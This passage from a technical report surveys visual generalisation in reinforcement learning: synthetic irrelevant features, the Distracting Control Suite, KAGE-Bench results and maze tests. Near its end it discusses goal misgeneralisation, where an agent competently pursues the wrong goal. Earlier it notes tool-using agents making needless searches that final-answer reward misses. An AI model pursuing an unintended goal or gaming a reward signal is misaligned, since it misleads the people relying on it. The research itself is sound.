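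*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) made the problem harder by shrinking the relevant features to a tenth of their size and training on only two levels. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the policy learns to rely more on large features. In the cart example, with weights that start at zero, shrinking the first number to a tenth of its size would cut its share of the action from a half to about 1%.

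The two-matrix policy solved the training levels but had a cost 24.9 above the optimum in new levels with 1,000 noise dimensions. Without control, the state shrinks by a fifth at each step. If the starting states have unit variance, the published settings imply an excess cost of about 28 for a policy that never acts, so the trained policy was only slightly better than doing nothing. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the policy to represent matching states in the two levels the same way, the excess fell to 0.03. The two levels therefore contained enough information to find a near-optimal policy, but adding a second matrix did not by itself produce one.

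### Simulated bodies and a memorisation test

Song and colleagues also applied the construction to standard simulated control tasks with nonlinear dynamics. They turned each state into 30 relevant and 100 irrelevant numbers, and trained small networks on ten levels with PPO. Test performance improved noticeably in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Swimmer, where it moves a jointed body through fluid. It did not improve noticeably in other tasks, even though the irrelevant features were constructed the same way.

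The effect of network size varied too. Extra layers helped in CartPole with tanh neurons, and wider layers helped in Swimmer with ReLU neurons. Stacking tanh layers could also make training itself harder, as in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

The convolutional networks received the state as an 84 by 84 image, with f filling one half and g_θ the other. NatureCNN generalised worst, IMPALA came next, and IMPALA-LARGE, which has more residual blocks, did best. The three networks rank in the same order on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels.

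A memorisation test then removed f, so the networks observed only g_θ(s). No policy can decode the state correctly under every possible g_θ, so a network can do well only by memorising how each training level encodes the state. The results below are for linear control as the underlying task.

| Network | Parameters | Levels it could memorise | Levels it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
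| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | None tested | 2 |

One would normally expect a larger network to memorise more. Song and colleagues suggest that the residual blocks act as implicit regularisation. Parameter count cannot be the main explanation, because NatureCNN and IMPALA differ in size by less than 4%.

Alternatively, the residual networks may have been harder to train on this task. Song and colleagues used the same training settings for all networks. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) later found that the right learning rate is crucial when comparing networks with different numbers of parameters. A network that fails to memorise with one set of settings might succeed with another.

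### From synthetic features to real images

The artificial tasks show that irrelevant features alone can cause a large generalisation gap, but not how much of the gap they cause in an ordinary game. In these tasks, the irrelevant features are random projections of the state, and h places them next to the relevant ones in a fixed arrangement. Anyone who knew the arrangement could solve the problem by penalising the weights on the irrelevant inputs. In Sonic, clouds and enemies move across the same pixels, so no fixed set of weights corresponds to the background.

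CoinRun is closer to a real game. Song and colleagues trained 16 network architectures on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen reached a training score of 10, but their test scores ranged from 3 to 6.5, so training reward is a poor predictor of generalisation here too. As in other Procgen games, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to irrelevant features and how much to unfamiliar layouts.

Some later authors also use "observational overfitting" for poor performance on new layouts. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) does so because it treats all levels of a game as parts of one decision process. Under Song and colleagues' definition, a new layout adds a separate difficulty.

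Sometimes even test reward does not reveal that an agent relies on an irrelevant feature. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) considers agents that can call tools such as a search engine. An irrelevant cue may lead an agent to run an unnecessary search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. A reward for the final answer does not penalise this, so the paper's main measure is how much the cue increases tool use.

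### Later results on network size

Most later work on network size and generalisation uses Procgen, which does not isolate observational overfitting, but the results suggest that a network's design matters more than its number of parameters.

In the standard IMPALA network, 84% of the parameters are in one layer, which receives the output of every filter at every position in the image. Trumpp and colleagues added global average pooling, which replaces each filter's outputs with their average over the whole image. Their largest pooled network scored 17% higher than IMPALA on unseen levels, with 35% fewer parameters.

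*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with and without pooling at several widths and image resolutions. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal, the best test score was 0.674 with pooling and 0.527 without. Most of the networks scored about 0.9 on their training levels. Higher resolution helped the pooled network most in games with small or distant objects, so part of its advantage may come from relevant features being clearer in the image.

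The evidence on depth is also mixed. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that extra layers lowered the performance of standard networks, but networks with pooling still performed well. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) found that, for agents learning to reach goals, doubling the depth to eight layers worked better than using even the widest networks in all three environments compared. Both results concern overall performance, not reliance on irrelevant features.

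The training algorithm may also matter. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) used VSOP, an algorithm that encourages exploration. They gave the network 16 recent frames instead of one, let its filters span time as well as space, and doubled the number of filters. These changes raised the typical test score from 0.43 to 0.70. A smaller version of the redesign, with eight frames and no extra filters, did not help PPO and made it worse in some games.

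Jiang also co-wrote the Sonic study. Jesson and Jiang suggest that PPO collects too little new information for a larger network to use, and that larger networks are more likely to memorise repeated data. The memorisation test suggested the opposite, but it used a linear control task, where an agent can improve without having to explore.

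## Colours, cameras and video backgrounds in the Distracting Control Suite

Camera images, unlike the observations in the linear tasks, mix relevant and irrelevant features in the same pixels. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) tested agents on such images by changing the appearance of six simulated control tasks but not their physics.

The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control problems. The agent has to catch a ball in a cup, swing a pole upright on a cart, spin an object with a finger, reach a target with a two-link arm, or make a two-legged walker or a cheetah-like body move forwards. The agent earns at most one point per simulator step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores range from 0 to 1,000.

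In the original tasks, the camera view, lighting and background are constant, so the image changes only when the task's state changes. An agent trained on these images never encounters visual changes that it should ignore.

### How the suite changes the images

The suite alters the scene just before the simulator draws it. The agent's actions drive the joints directly and don't depend on the camera, so the changes should pass the action-replay check. Each change has a difficulty scale β from 0 to 1. The changes stay fixed for a whole episode in the static version and vary smoothly from frame to frame in the dynamic version.

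For object colours, the suite draws a new value for each red, green and blue channel at the start of an episode. If the original value is x, the new one is

x₀ ~ U(x − β, x + β)

where U means that every value in the range is equally likely. In the dynamic version, each channel then drifts:

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + N(0, 0.03β)

The added term is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03β, and the channel always stays within β of its original value.

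A brown body with red, green and blue values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 stays roughly brown when β = 0.1, because red can range only from 0.6 to 0.8, green from 0.4 to 0.6 and blue from 0.2 to 0.4. In the dynamic version at this β, a channel typically changes by 0.003 per step and drifts by about 0.03 over 100 steps. With β = 0.6, the body can be almost any colour. The range for green, for example, runs from −0.1 to 1.1, which covers every value a channel can have.

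The camera can swing sideways, rise and roll by up to 90° multiplied by β in each case. Its distance can vary between 1 − 0.5β and 1 + 1.5β times the original. With β = 0.2, the angle limits are 18° and the camera can be between 10% closer and 30% further away. It keeps pointing at the walker or the cheetah as they move, and at the agent's starting position in tasks with a fixed camera.

The backgrounds come from DAVIS 2017, a public collection of short videos. The static version shows one frame for the whole episode. The dynamic version plays the video forwards and then backwards to avoid sudden cuts. Background difficulty means either the number of different videos or the weight of the video when the suite blends it with the original sky. The floor would hide much of the background, so Stone and colleagues made it fully transparent in the arm task and mostly transparent in three others.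 They left it solid for the walker and the cheetah, which need to see the ground.

At the highest camera settings, the images may no longer show what the agent needs. The walker and the cheetah move in a vertical plane, and a camera swung round by 90° looks along their path, so their leg angles are hard to see. The results at low settings are easier to interpret because a turn of 9° or 18° hides very little.

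### Training on clean images

Stone and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and QT-Opt. SAC trains one network to estimate future reward and another to choose actions, while QT-Opt trains only the estimating network and searches for the action with the highest estimate. They ran each algorithm with and without random cropping, which shifts the training images by a few pixels at random. They trained every agent for 500,000 simulator steps, using five random seeds per task, and then tested it on 100 episodes.

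Even without any visual changes, cropping raised SAC's average score over the six tasks from 265 to 836 and QT-Opt's from 372 to 820.

In the first experiment, a zero-shot test, agents trained only on the original images and were then evaluated on each change separately. The table shows where the best methods lost half of their score.

| Change | Half of the score lost at | What that setting means |
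|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 0.6 | Objects can have almost any colour |
| Camera | 0.2 | Turns of up to 18°, and a distance of 0.9 to 1.3 times the original |
| Background | Below 0.1 | Less than 10% video, more than 90% original sky |

The three scales have different units, so 0.6 and 0.2 do not mean that colour is three times easier than camera position. Colour and background are easier to compare, because a scale of 0.1 limits both to a shift of about 0.1 per channel. The agents tolerated much larger shifts in object colour, so the size of the pixel changes cannot explain why the backgrounds were so harmful. A new object colour shifts a whole surface by the same amount and leaves its outline in place, whereas a faint video adds edges and texture to a region that always looked the same in training. The network had not learned how to respond to patterns there.

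The scores did not visibly differ between static and dynamic changes, so the unfamiliar appearance alone was apparently enough to mislead the agents. These scores don't show whether the problem arose in the encoder or in the later layers.

### Training with the changes present

In the second experiment, the changes were present in both training and testing. A low score may therefore also mean that the agent never learned the task. This experiment serves as one of the controls described earlier, in which the agent is trained on the test rendering.

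Agents trained on clean images lost half their score when a video background was added at less than a tenth of full strength. In the control, QT-Opt with cropping trained with four moving videos at full strength and kept 87% of its clean score. The images with video backgrounds therefore still contained most of what the agent needed, and the clean-trained agents failed because of what they had learned to rely on.

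Training with a varying camera also helped, but training with varying colours made little difference. One likely reason is that the agents already coped with small colour changes. Large changes leave more room for improvement, but they make the task harder to learn, which can cancel the benefit.

Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, provide evidence for this second effect. They used SAC with cropping to train agents to push a yellow cube to a red disc with a simulated robot arm. Some agents trained on the original scene, and others on the random colours from the test. The tests also varied the camera, lighting and texture.

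| Training images | Score on the original scene | Score with random colours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 14.5 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Random colours | 9.3 | 7.8 | 1.5 |

Varied training cut the generalisation gap by almost 6 points, but nearly all of that came from worse performance on the original scene. The test score rose by only 0.6, far less than the standard deviations between runs (3.4 and 7.0). In the DeepMind Control tasks, agents that trained on the test colours either failed to learn or settled on a mediocre policy.

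Colour changes can also remove information, because an object's outline fades when its new colour is close to that of whatever is behind it. This should be rare at low settings but more common when almost any colour is possible.

### Adding more background videos

Stone and colleagues also varied the number of training videos, up to 60, and tested the agents on those videos and on 30 new ones. As the number grew, scores on the training videos fell, while scores on the new videos rose at first and then levelled off.

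The fall occurs partly because agents get less training on each video as the number of videos grows. All agents trained for 500,000 steps, which allows 125,000 steps per video with four videos but only about 8,300 with 60. With a few videos, a network can also learn to handle each one separately, for instance by picking out the robot through its contrast with that particular footage, but this becomes harder with more videos.

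The same pressure helps with new videos, because a rule that ignores everything except the robot works for any background. More variety makes the agent more likely to learn this rule instead of one that works only for familiar footage, provided it still gets enough practice to learn the task itself. The levelling off probably occurs where the extra difficulty cancels the benefit of the extra variety. The image encoder had only four convolutional layers, and a larger network or longer training might move that point.

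Training with moving videos worked better than training with still frames. With four backgrounds, QT-Opt with cropping kept 87% of its clean score in the dynamic version but only 60% in the static one. Stone and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from seeing a different image in every frame. The step limit allows about 500 episodes, so an agent in the static version sees at most about 500 different backgrounds.

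They report the same advantage for moving cameras, but in their detailed results for camera scales of 0.1 and 0.2, all the methods with cropping did better when the camera stayed still within each episode. A moving camera provides more viewpoints, but it also makes it harder to tell the robot's movement from the camera's, and at small angles the extra variety may not make up for this.

### All three changes together

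For their main benchmark, Stone and colleagues combined the colour, camera and background changes in both training and testing. The easy level sets the colour and camera scales to 0.1 and uses four videos, while the medium level sets them to 0.2 and uses eight. The released code, Google Research's *suite utils* (2024), adds a hard level with scales of 0.3 and no limit on the number of videos.

The table gives the average scores over the six tasks. "Cropping" here means one random crop per image.

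| Method (2021) | No changes | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC with cropping | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt with cropping | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

QT-Opt with cropping scored highest of these methods at every level with visual changes, but its score still fell from 820 to 317 at the easy static level and to 103 at the medium dynamic level. These are scores of 2021 methods, and the tasks allow higher ones. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 701 at the easy dynamic level.

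Scores on the original tasks poorly predicted scores with visual distractions. SAC and QT-Opt scored almost the same with cropping and no visual changes, but at the easy static level QT-Opt scored about 74% more.

To find out how much an agent can earn without useful vision, Stone and colleagues also turned the camera away from the task, keeping the other settings at the medium level. At the medium dynamic level, the ordinary agents scored only slightly higher than this blind agent. An agent that scored 103 could have earned most of those points without seeing the robot, so although 103 is 13% of 820, the score does not show that the agent kept 13% of its visual skill.

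The scores in the last column of the table are so uniform because every method scores close to what a blind agent can, so the benchmark can no longer be used to separate good methods from bad ones. Cropping, for example, more than doubled QT-Opt's score on the original tasks but raised it by only 16 points at the medium dynamic level. These low scores reflect a failure to learn rather than a failure to transfer, because the agents had trained on the same kinds of images they were tested on and had still learned very little in 500,000 steps.

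The results also differ between tasks in ways the averages don't show. At the easy level, QT-Opt with cropping averaged 317 in the static version and 343 in the dynamic one. But it scored much lower on the finger task in the dynamic version (393, compared with 711 in the static one) and much higher on the arm task (428, compared with 181). Stone and colleagues describe the cheetah and the walker as more sensitive than the other tasks because of their lower scores, but the cheetah's score was already low without any changes, at 538. It kept 41% of that score in the static version (220), while the arm task kept 19% (181 out of 969).

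### More than the product of the separate losses

Stone and colleagues also compared the combined loss with the loss from each change alone. At the easy dynamic level, QT-Opt with cropping kept 0.80 of its clean score with only the camera changes, 0.97 with only the colour changes and 0.87 with only the background videos. If each change removed its own share regardless of the others, the agent would keep

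0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 = 0.68

of its clean score, or about 554 points. It actually kept 0.42, or 343 points. Adding up the three losses instead of multiplying the ratios gives an expected 0.64, which is also far too high.

| Level | Camera only | Colour only | Background only | Expected (product) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, static | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Easy, dynamic | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
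| Medium, static | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Medium, dynamic | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The observed score was below the product in all 16 of Stone and colleagues' comparisons (four methods at four levels). The shortfall was larger in the dynamic versions. At the medium dynamic level, QT-Opt with cropping scored only a third of the product.

One plausible reason is that each change alone leaves other cues intact. If only the background varies, the robot keeps the same colours and the agent sees it from the same angle. If only the colours vary, the robot still stands out against a familiar background. When everything varies, the agent has to recognise the robot by its shape across changing viewpoints and scenery, which is much harder to learn in the same number of steps.

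Averaging over tasks can make two changes appear to interact when they don't. Suppose there are two tasks with equal clean scores. The camera change reduces the first task's score to zero and doesn't affect the second, while the video background reduces the second to zero and doesn't affect the first. Each change alone halves the average, so the product of the two ratios is 0.25, but both together reduce the average to zero. This looks like a strong interaction, although neither task has one. If both changes reduced the same task's score to zero and didn't affect the other, the combined ratio would be 0.5, and the combination would look milder than the product. Separate ratios for each task would show how much of the shortfall is a true interaction.

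The points that a blind agent can earn have the opposite effect. Visual changes can't remove these points, so they keep the observed score up and make the shortfall look smaller than it is. Results from a real robot arm, covered later in this report, address whether visual changes combine in the same way on a physical robot.

### Related suites

Several other suites make similar changes but differ in what they change and whether the agent sees the changes during training. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) placed videos of driving cars behind video games and simulated bodies. Hansen and Wang released the DMControl Generalization Benchmark together with their training method. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (Grigsby and Qi, 2020) introduced DMC Remastered, which can vary each visual factor in isolation.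 Ortiz and colleagues used the Distracting Control Suite to generate some of the images in their dataset, DMC-VB.

| Suite | Tasks | What changes | Changes present in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Environments | 16 Atari games and 4 simulated bodies | Background video | Yes, from the same 840 videos as in the test |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | 5 DeepMind Control tasks | Colours or background video | No |
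| DMC Remastered | DeepMind Control tasks | Several visual factors, together or separately | Depends on the experiment |
| Distracting Control Suite | 6 DeepMind Control tasks | Colours, camera and background | Both versions |
| DMC-VB | 3 DeepMind Control tasks and 7 mazes | Colours, camera and background, or maze textures | Yes, with new examples in the test |

Kirk and colleagues consider the Distracting Control Suite the most fully featured of the DeepMind Control variants. They also count Natural Environments as one of these variants, although its simulated bodies come from a different collection, OpenAI Gym.

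Natural Environments shows that a small loss in score doesn't necessarily mean an agent is robust. When Zhang and colleagues added videos to the simulated-body tasks, scores hardly changed. But two standard algorithms learned equally good policies when random noise replaced the whole image, because the agents were repeating a useful pattern of movement without using the image. The videos caused much larger losses in many of the Atari games, where the right action depends more on what is on the screen. Robustness to noise is also weak evidence of robustness to real scenery. In Amidar, random noise in the background hardly affected two of the algorithms, but a video lowered their scores drastically.

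Scores on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark depend heavily on how much of the background is replaced. The easier video test replaces only the sky, while the harder one replaces everything behind the robot, including the floor. SAC with cropping, trained on clean images, scored 606 on the walking task in the easier test and 56 in the harder one. Hansen and Wang found that agents tended to rely on features such as shadows, which can correlate with reward in training but may be missing in the test. Replacing the floor removes such cues, so the distracting video may not be the only cause of the lower score.

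An agent can fail even when it is trained on the same images it is tested on. Grigsby and Qi trained separate agents on the walking task with its original look and with three new ones. Two methods did well on all four, but SAC with image augmentation collapsed early in training on one of the new looks. A researcher who used that agent as the control could have wrongly concluded that the images lacked necessary information, even though the other two methods learned the task from them.

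In DMC-VB, Ortiz and colleagues measured a representation gap between image-based and state-based agents that was small without visual changes but wide with moving backgrounds and cameras. In many tasks, the visual changes harmed agents that had imitated an expert more than those that had imitated a mediocre policy. Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of states in the mediocre recordings. An agent trained on them that misreads an image and makes a mistake is more likely to end up in a situation that its training data included. The loss from a purely visual change can therefore depend on how well the training data cover the states that the agent's mistakes lead to.

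## One visual change at a time in KAGE-Bench

The Distracting Control Suite covers three kinds of visual change, and running many separate tests in its simulator takes a lot of computation. KAGE-Bench, which Cherepanov and colleagues released in 2026, covers many more kinds and tests them one at a time. Its game runs at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor.

Some earlier benchmarks were broader. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that existing benchmarks covered too few tasks and kinds of generalisation. Their benchmark includes walking, manipulation, navigation and driving, with new textures, lighting, viewpoints, layouts and robot bodies. But, as with Procgen, a low overall score could have several causes, because new layouts and bodies change more than the images. Cherepanov and colleagues gave up this breadth to make the causes of a low score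 easier to identify.

### The game and its 34 pairs

In the game, a character runs to the right over ground that rises and falls in steps, and must jump to get past obstacles. At each time step, the agent receives one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and presses any combination of left, right and jump. An episode lasts 500 time steps. A configuration file sets 93 parameters, from the background picture to the strength of gravity.

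A pair consists of two configurations, one for training and one for testing, with the same physics and rewards. According to Cherepanov and colleagues, exactly one visual parameter differs within each pair. This is slightly too strict, since one pair replaces a teal circle with a pink line and so changes both shape and colour. The 34 pairs form six suites:

- Agent appearance (5 pairs) changes the character's shape, colour or sprite, the animated figure that represents it.
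- Background (10 pairs) changes the colour or picture behind the game.
- Distractors (6 pairs) adds other characters or moving shapes that have no effect on play.
- Effects (3 pairs) adds coloured or white points of light.
- Filters (9 pairs) alters the whole image, for example its brightness, hue or noise.
- Layout (1 pair) turns the platforms from cyan to red. Despite its name, it does not rearrange them, so this is also observation-level variation.

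Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same type of agent, and deliberately included some pairs with large gaps and some with small ones. The average for a suite therefore depends partly on which pairs they picked.

### Training and scoring

The agents learned with PPO and a network of three convolutional layers. They saw only the current frame, so they could not tell whether the character was rising or falling. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents per pair from different random seeds, for 25 million steps each. They tested every agent in both configurations about five times during training, with 128 episodes per test.

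Besides return, they used three measures:

- Distance is how far to the right the character gets. It moves at most one unit per step, so the maximum is about 500.
- Progress is distance divided by 490.
- Success is the share of episodes in which the character covers at least 490 units.

Success is a strict measure, because an agent fails if it loses more than about ten of its 500 steps. A run of 480 units counts as a failure even though it covers almost the whole course.

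For each measure, Cherepanov and colleagues kept each agent's best result from any point in training, then averaged over the ten agents. This shows how well the agents could transfer if training stopped at the ideal moment, but finding that moment requires the test scores. The best distance and the best success rate may also come from different moments, so the averages may not describe any single version of an agent. Large gaps are still convincing because they remain even when the agents' best test results are used.

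| Suite | Distance, training → test | Success, training → test | Share of success lost | Return, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent appearance | 397 → 387 | 0.76 → 0.60 | 21% | −293 → −409 |
| Distractors | 413 → 397 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 31% | −178 → −307 |
| Background | 463 → 323 | 0.90 → 0.42 | 53% | −118 → −936 |
| Layout (platform colour) | 452 → 434 | 0.86 → 0.32 | 63% | −119 → −280 |
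| Effects (lighting) | 426 → 338 | 0.82 → 0.16 | 80% | −224 → −725 |
| Filters | 431 → 381 | 0.83 → 0.11 | 87% | −205 → −652 |

Holding down right and jump achieves 59% success. Only the agent-appearance suite has a higher average test success, by one percentage point.

### A negligible, a moderate and a severe gap

Three pairs from the distractors suite show the range of results. In the first two, the agent controls a skeleton and the test adds more skeletons. The added skeletons stay at fixed places in the game world in one pair and follow the camera in the other. In the third pair, the agent controls a teal circle and the test adds seven more teal circles.

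| Added in the test | Distance, training → test | Success, training → test | Return, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeletons at fixed places | 353 → 351 | 0.70 → 0.69 | −262 → −276 |
| Skeletons that follow the camera | 361 → 342 | 0.70 → 0.48 | −274 → −451 |
| Seven matching circles | 405 → 354 | 0.75 → 0.06 | −200 → −618 |

The training score of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.15, as one would expect if seven agents had learned to succeed every time and three had never succeeded, so it doesn't mean that a typical agent succeeded 70% of the time. If the agents did split this way, the seven successful ones still succeeded in about 69% of episodes when skeletons followed the camera (0.48 / 0.70).

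The skeletons at fixed places probably did little harm because they were rarely in view. By default, a level is 16 screens long and contains 5 to 20 such characters, an average of fewer than one per screen. The skeletons that follow the camera are always visible.

The matching circles may have confused the agents about which circle they controlled. In another experiment, success fell as the number of matching shapes rose from 0 to 11. But resemblance is not the only problem, since indigo circles also reduced a teal circle's success from 0.99 to 0.57.

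Adding copies of the character does a lot of harm, even though changing the character itself does little. This may be because the network identifies the character as a small object that stands out from the scenery, whatever its exact appearance. A new sprite would still fit that description, but so would the extra circles. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### When return and success disagree

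With the default settings, the agent earns 0.2 points for each new unit of distance. It loses 0.1 points per step, 10 points whenever it presses jump and 5 points for every step in which the character does not move horizontally. A full run with six jumps therefore earns

500 × 0.2 − 500 × 0.1 − 6 × 10 = −10

The best agents had average returns close to this. The penalties for jumps and delays are so large that they mainly determine return, while success depends only on distance. Holding down right and jump gives a return of about −5,000, which jump penalties alone explain.

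The two measures can rank the same pair of tests in opposite orders:

| Visual change | Distance in test | Success, training → test | Return, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background picture | 491 | 0.94 → 0.85 | −28 → −198 |
| Indigo circles added | 479 | 0.99 → 0.57 | −15 → −131 |

The new picture lowered return more, but the circles caused many more failures. The reward settings may explain this difference. With the new picture, the averages are consistent with about 20 jumps per run, most of them unnecessary but not slowing the agent. With the circles, the averages are consistent with about seven jumps and a delay of 20 steps, which is long enough to miss the threshold. These are rough estimates, because the best distance and return may come from different moments in training.

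A return of −131 also looks good compared with the −3,900 from random actions, so someone who saw only the returns could easily conclude that the circles did little harm.

The same disagreement appears between whole suites. Backgrounds caused the largest fall in return, 817 points, while filters caused the largest fall in success. (The paper gives the background gap as 691, which does not match its own averages for training and testing.)

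Average distance can also hide failures. When the test removed all colour from the image, agents still covered 436 units on average, but their success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When it changed the colours at random in every frame, average distance rose slightly, from 407 to 421, while success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. Distance may have risen because the flickering colours made agents that had failed to learn the game vary their actions enough to get unstuck.

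The success threshold requires near-perfect play, so these results don't mean that the agents could no longer play. Distance measures how much of the basic skill remains. An agent that covers 436 units has lost about 13% of the distance.

### Why backgrounds do more harm than sprites

The average for the background suite combines two very different groups of results.

| Training background | Test background | Distance, training → test | Success, training → test |
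|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 456 → 124 | 0.90 → 0.01 |
| Black | Purple | 453 → 183 | 0.90 → 0.07 |
| Black | 128 pictures | 456 → 227 | 0.90 → 0.06 |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 415 → 407 | 0.80 → 0.65 |
| One picture | Another picture | 498 → 491 | 0.94 → 0.85 |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 412 → 412 | 0.77 → 0.78 |

Across the whole suite, the five pairs trained on black backgrounds averaged 0.03 test success, compared with 0.83 for the other five. Agents trained with pictures or several colours lost at most 19% of their success on a new background, while a new character reduced success by 8% to 31%. New backgrounds are therefore much more harmful than new characters only for agents trained on black.

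One likely reason is that black pixels enter the network as zeros, which produce no weight updates in the first layer, so training on an empty black background doesn't teach that layer to ignore scenery. A purple background then fills most of the image with unfamiliar input, whereas the character's sprite covers at most 16 by 24 pixels, about 2% of the image. Training with even one background picture may help, because by default the picture scrolls more slowly than the platforms, so the scenery behind them changes as the character moves.

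This cannot fully explain why filters lower success. Removing colour or rotating every hue by 180° leaves a black background black, yet success fell to 0.02 and 0.01. The agents must also have relied on the colours of the platforms or the character. The platforms appear to matter more, since recolouring them cut success from 0.86 to 0.32, while turning the character from teal to pink cut it only from 0.99 to 0.85. Merging pixels into coarse blocks lowered success less than most filters did (from 0.67 to 0.44), so colour and brightness may matter more to these agents than fine detail.

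Cherepanov and colleagues also trained agents on black backgrounds and tested them on sets of backgrounds that grew one colour at a time, starting with black and white, then adding red and other colours. In the first version of the paper, they called the fall in success a dose-response trend. In the later version, they explain that each episode still had a single background, so adding colours only made black less common. If an agent succeeded only on black, its success rate would fall from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% as colours were added, even if every new colour were equally hard.

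KAGE-Bench records behaviour, so its results do not show what happened inside the network. Zelezetsky and colleagues, from the same research group, studied this in a similar platform game by freezing a trained encoder, keeping the state fixed and varying the background, the distractors or the character's appearance. The encoder's output varied almost entirely along directions in which it had already varied during training, when the character's position and the terrain changed. The rest of the network might therefore respond to a new background as if it were a new situation in the game, although the experiment does not prove this. Inverting the colours or making all three changes together also produced variation in new directions.

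Zelezetsky and colleagues also report that ten directions account for 85% to 96% of the shift in the encoder's average output. This figure is harder to interpret because the training images covered many states while the state was fixed in the test images, so the average could have shifted even without a visual change.

### Later results with altered training images

For the 2026 conference version of the paper, Cherepanov and colleagues tried other training methods on eight of the hardest pairs. One was PPO with randomly coloured patches pasted over the training images. This method reached a training success of 1.00 on all eight pairs and improved test results on seven.

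| Test change | Success, PPO | Success, PPO with coloured patches |
|---|---|---|
| Seven matching circles | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four lights | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Higher brightness | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Bright centre | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Hues rotated by 180° | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Red platforms | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The other two pairs replaced a black background. With patches, the average return rose from −1,979 to −304 on random noise and from −1,489 to −261 on purple. The red platforms were the exception, perhaps because agents that had learned to ignore coloured patches also ignored platforms in an unfamiliar colour.

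Four other methods succeeded in only about 1% of training episodes: PPO with random cropping and resizing, and the algorithms CURL, DrQ and SVEA. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute this to changes in the image's geometry, since an agent can time a jump only if it knows exactly how far away the obstacle is. Comparing the two versions of PPO supports this explanation, because they differ only in how they alter the images. The evidence from the other three methods is weaker because they also use different learning algorithms and ran through a software adapter. In the Distracting Control Suite, by contrast, random cropping greatly improved scores.

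### How far the results extend

All these results come from one simple game, and nearly all from PPO agents that see one frame at a time. An agent with memory could use movement to tell its character from the distractors, so it might struggle with different changes. The designers also chose which visual properties to vary, and left out camera angle and perspective. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore warn against treating the order of the suites as a general ranking of difficulty.

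The benchmark also lacks agents trained directly on the filtered or specially lit images. The agents trained on background pictures show that those scenes contain enough information to play well, but there is no equivalent evidence for heavy noise or extreme brightness, so some of the drop in performance under those filters may come from details the agent could no longer see.

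## New starting states in mazes and CoinRun

KAGE-Bench changes only what the agent sees. In a state-level test, the objects look the same as in training but are in new places, so an agent can see everything clearly and still fail because it never learned the right actions for that arrangement.

### A five-cell maze

In this example, a T-shaped maze has two cells in the stem, a junction above them and one cell on either side of the junction. The agent starts at the bottom of the stem. In training, the walls are grey and a piece of cheese lies in the left-hand cell. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The table shows the best action in each cell.

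| Cell | Training | Green walls | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of stem | Up | Up | Up |
| Top of stem | Up | Up | Up |
| Junction | Left | Left | Right |
| Left-hand cell | (cheese) | (cheese) | Right |
| Right-hand cell | Left | Left | (cheese) |

Suppose an agent has memorised the route "up, up, left", and its encoder correctly represents the positions of the agent and the cheese whatever the colour of the walls. The agent succeeds every time with green walls but fails every time the cheese is on the right. It fails because its policy doesn't use the cheese's new position, even though the encoder represents it correctly.

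A third test puts the cheese back on the left but starts the agent in the right-hand cell. An agent that has practised only the route from the stem may do anything there, while one that has learned to head for the left-hand cell from anywhere will succeed. The new start distinguishes these two agents, which both fail when the cheese moves. The LIBERO-Plus tests, covered later, similarly change the starting pose of a robot arm.

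In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts effectively, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it acts competently but pursues the wrong goal. To test the distinction, they scripted paths on a 20 by 20 grid and asked whether each path was better explained by an agent heading for a particular cell or by a fixed rule that picks each move from the type of cell ahead. Paths to the goal's old position counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as paths to its true position. The probability was 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

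### CoinRun with the coin moved

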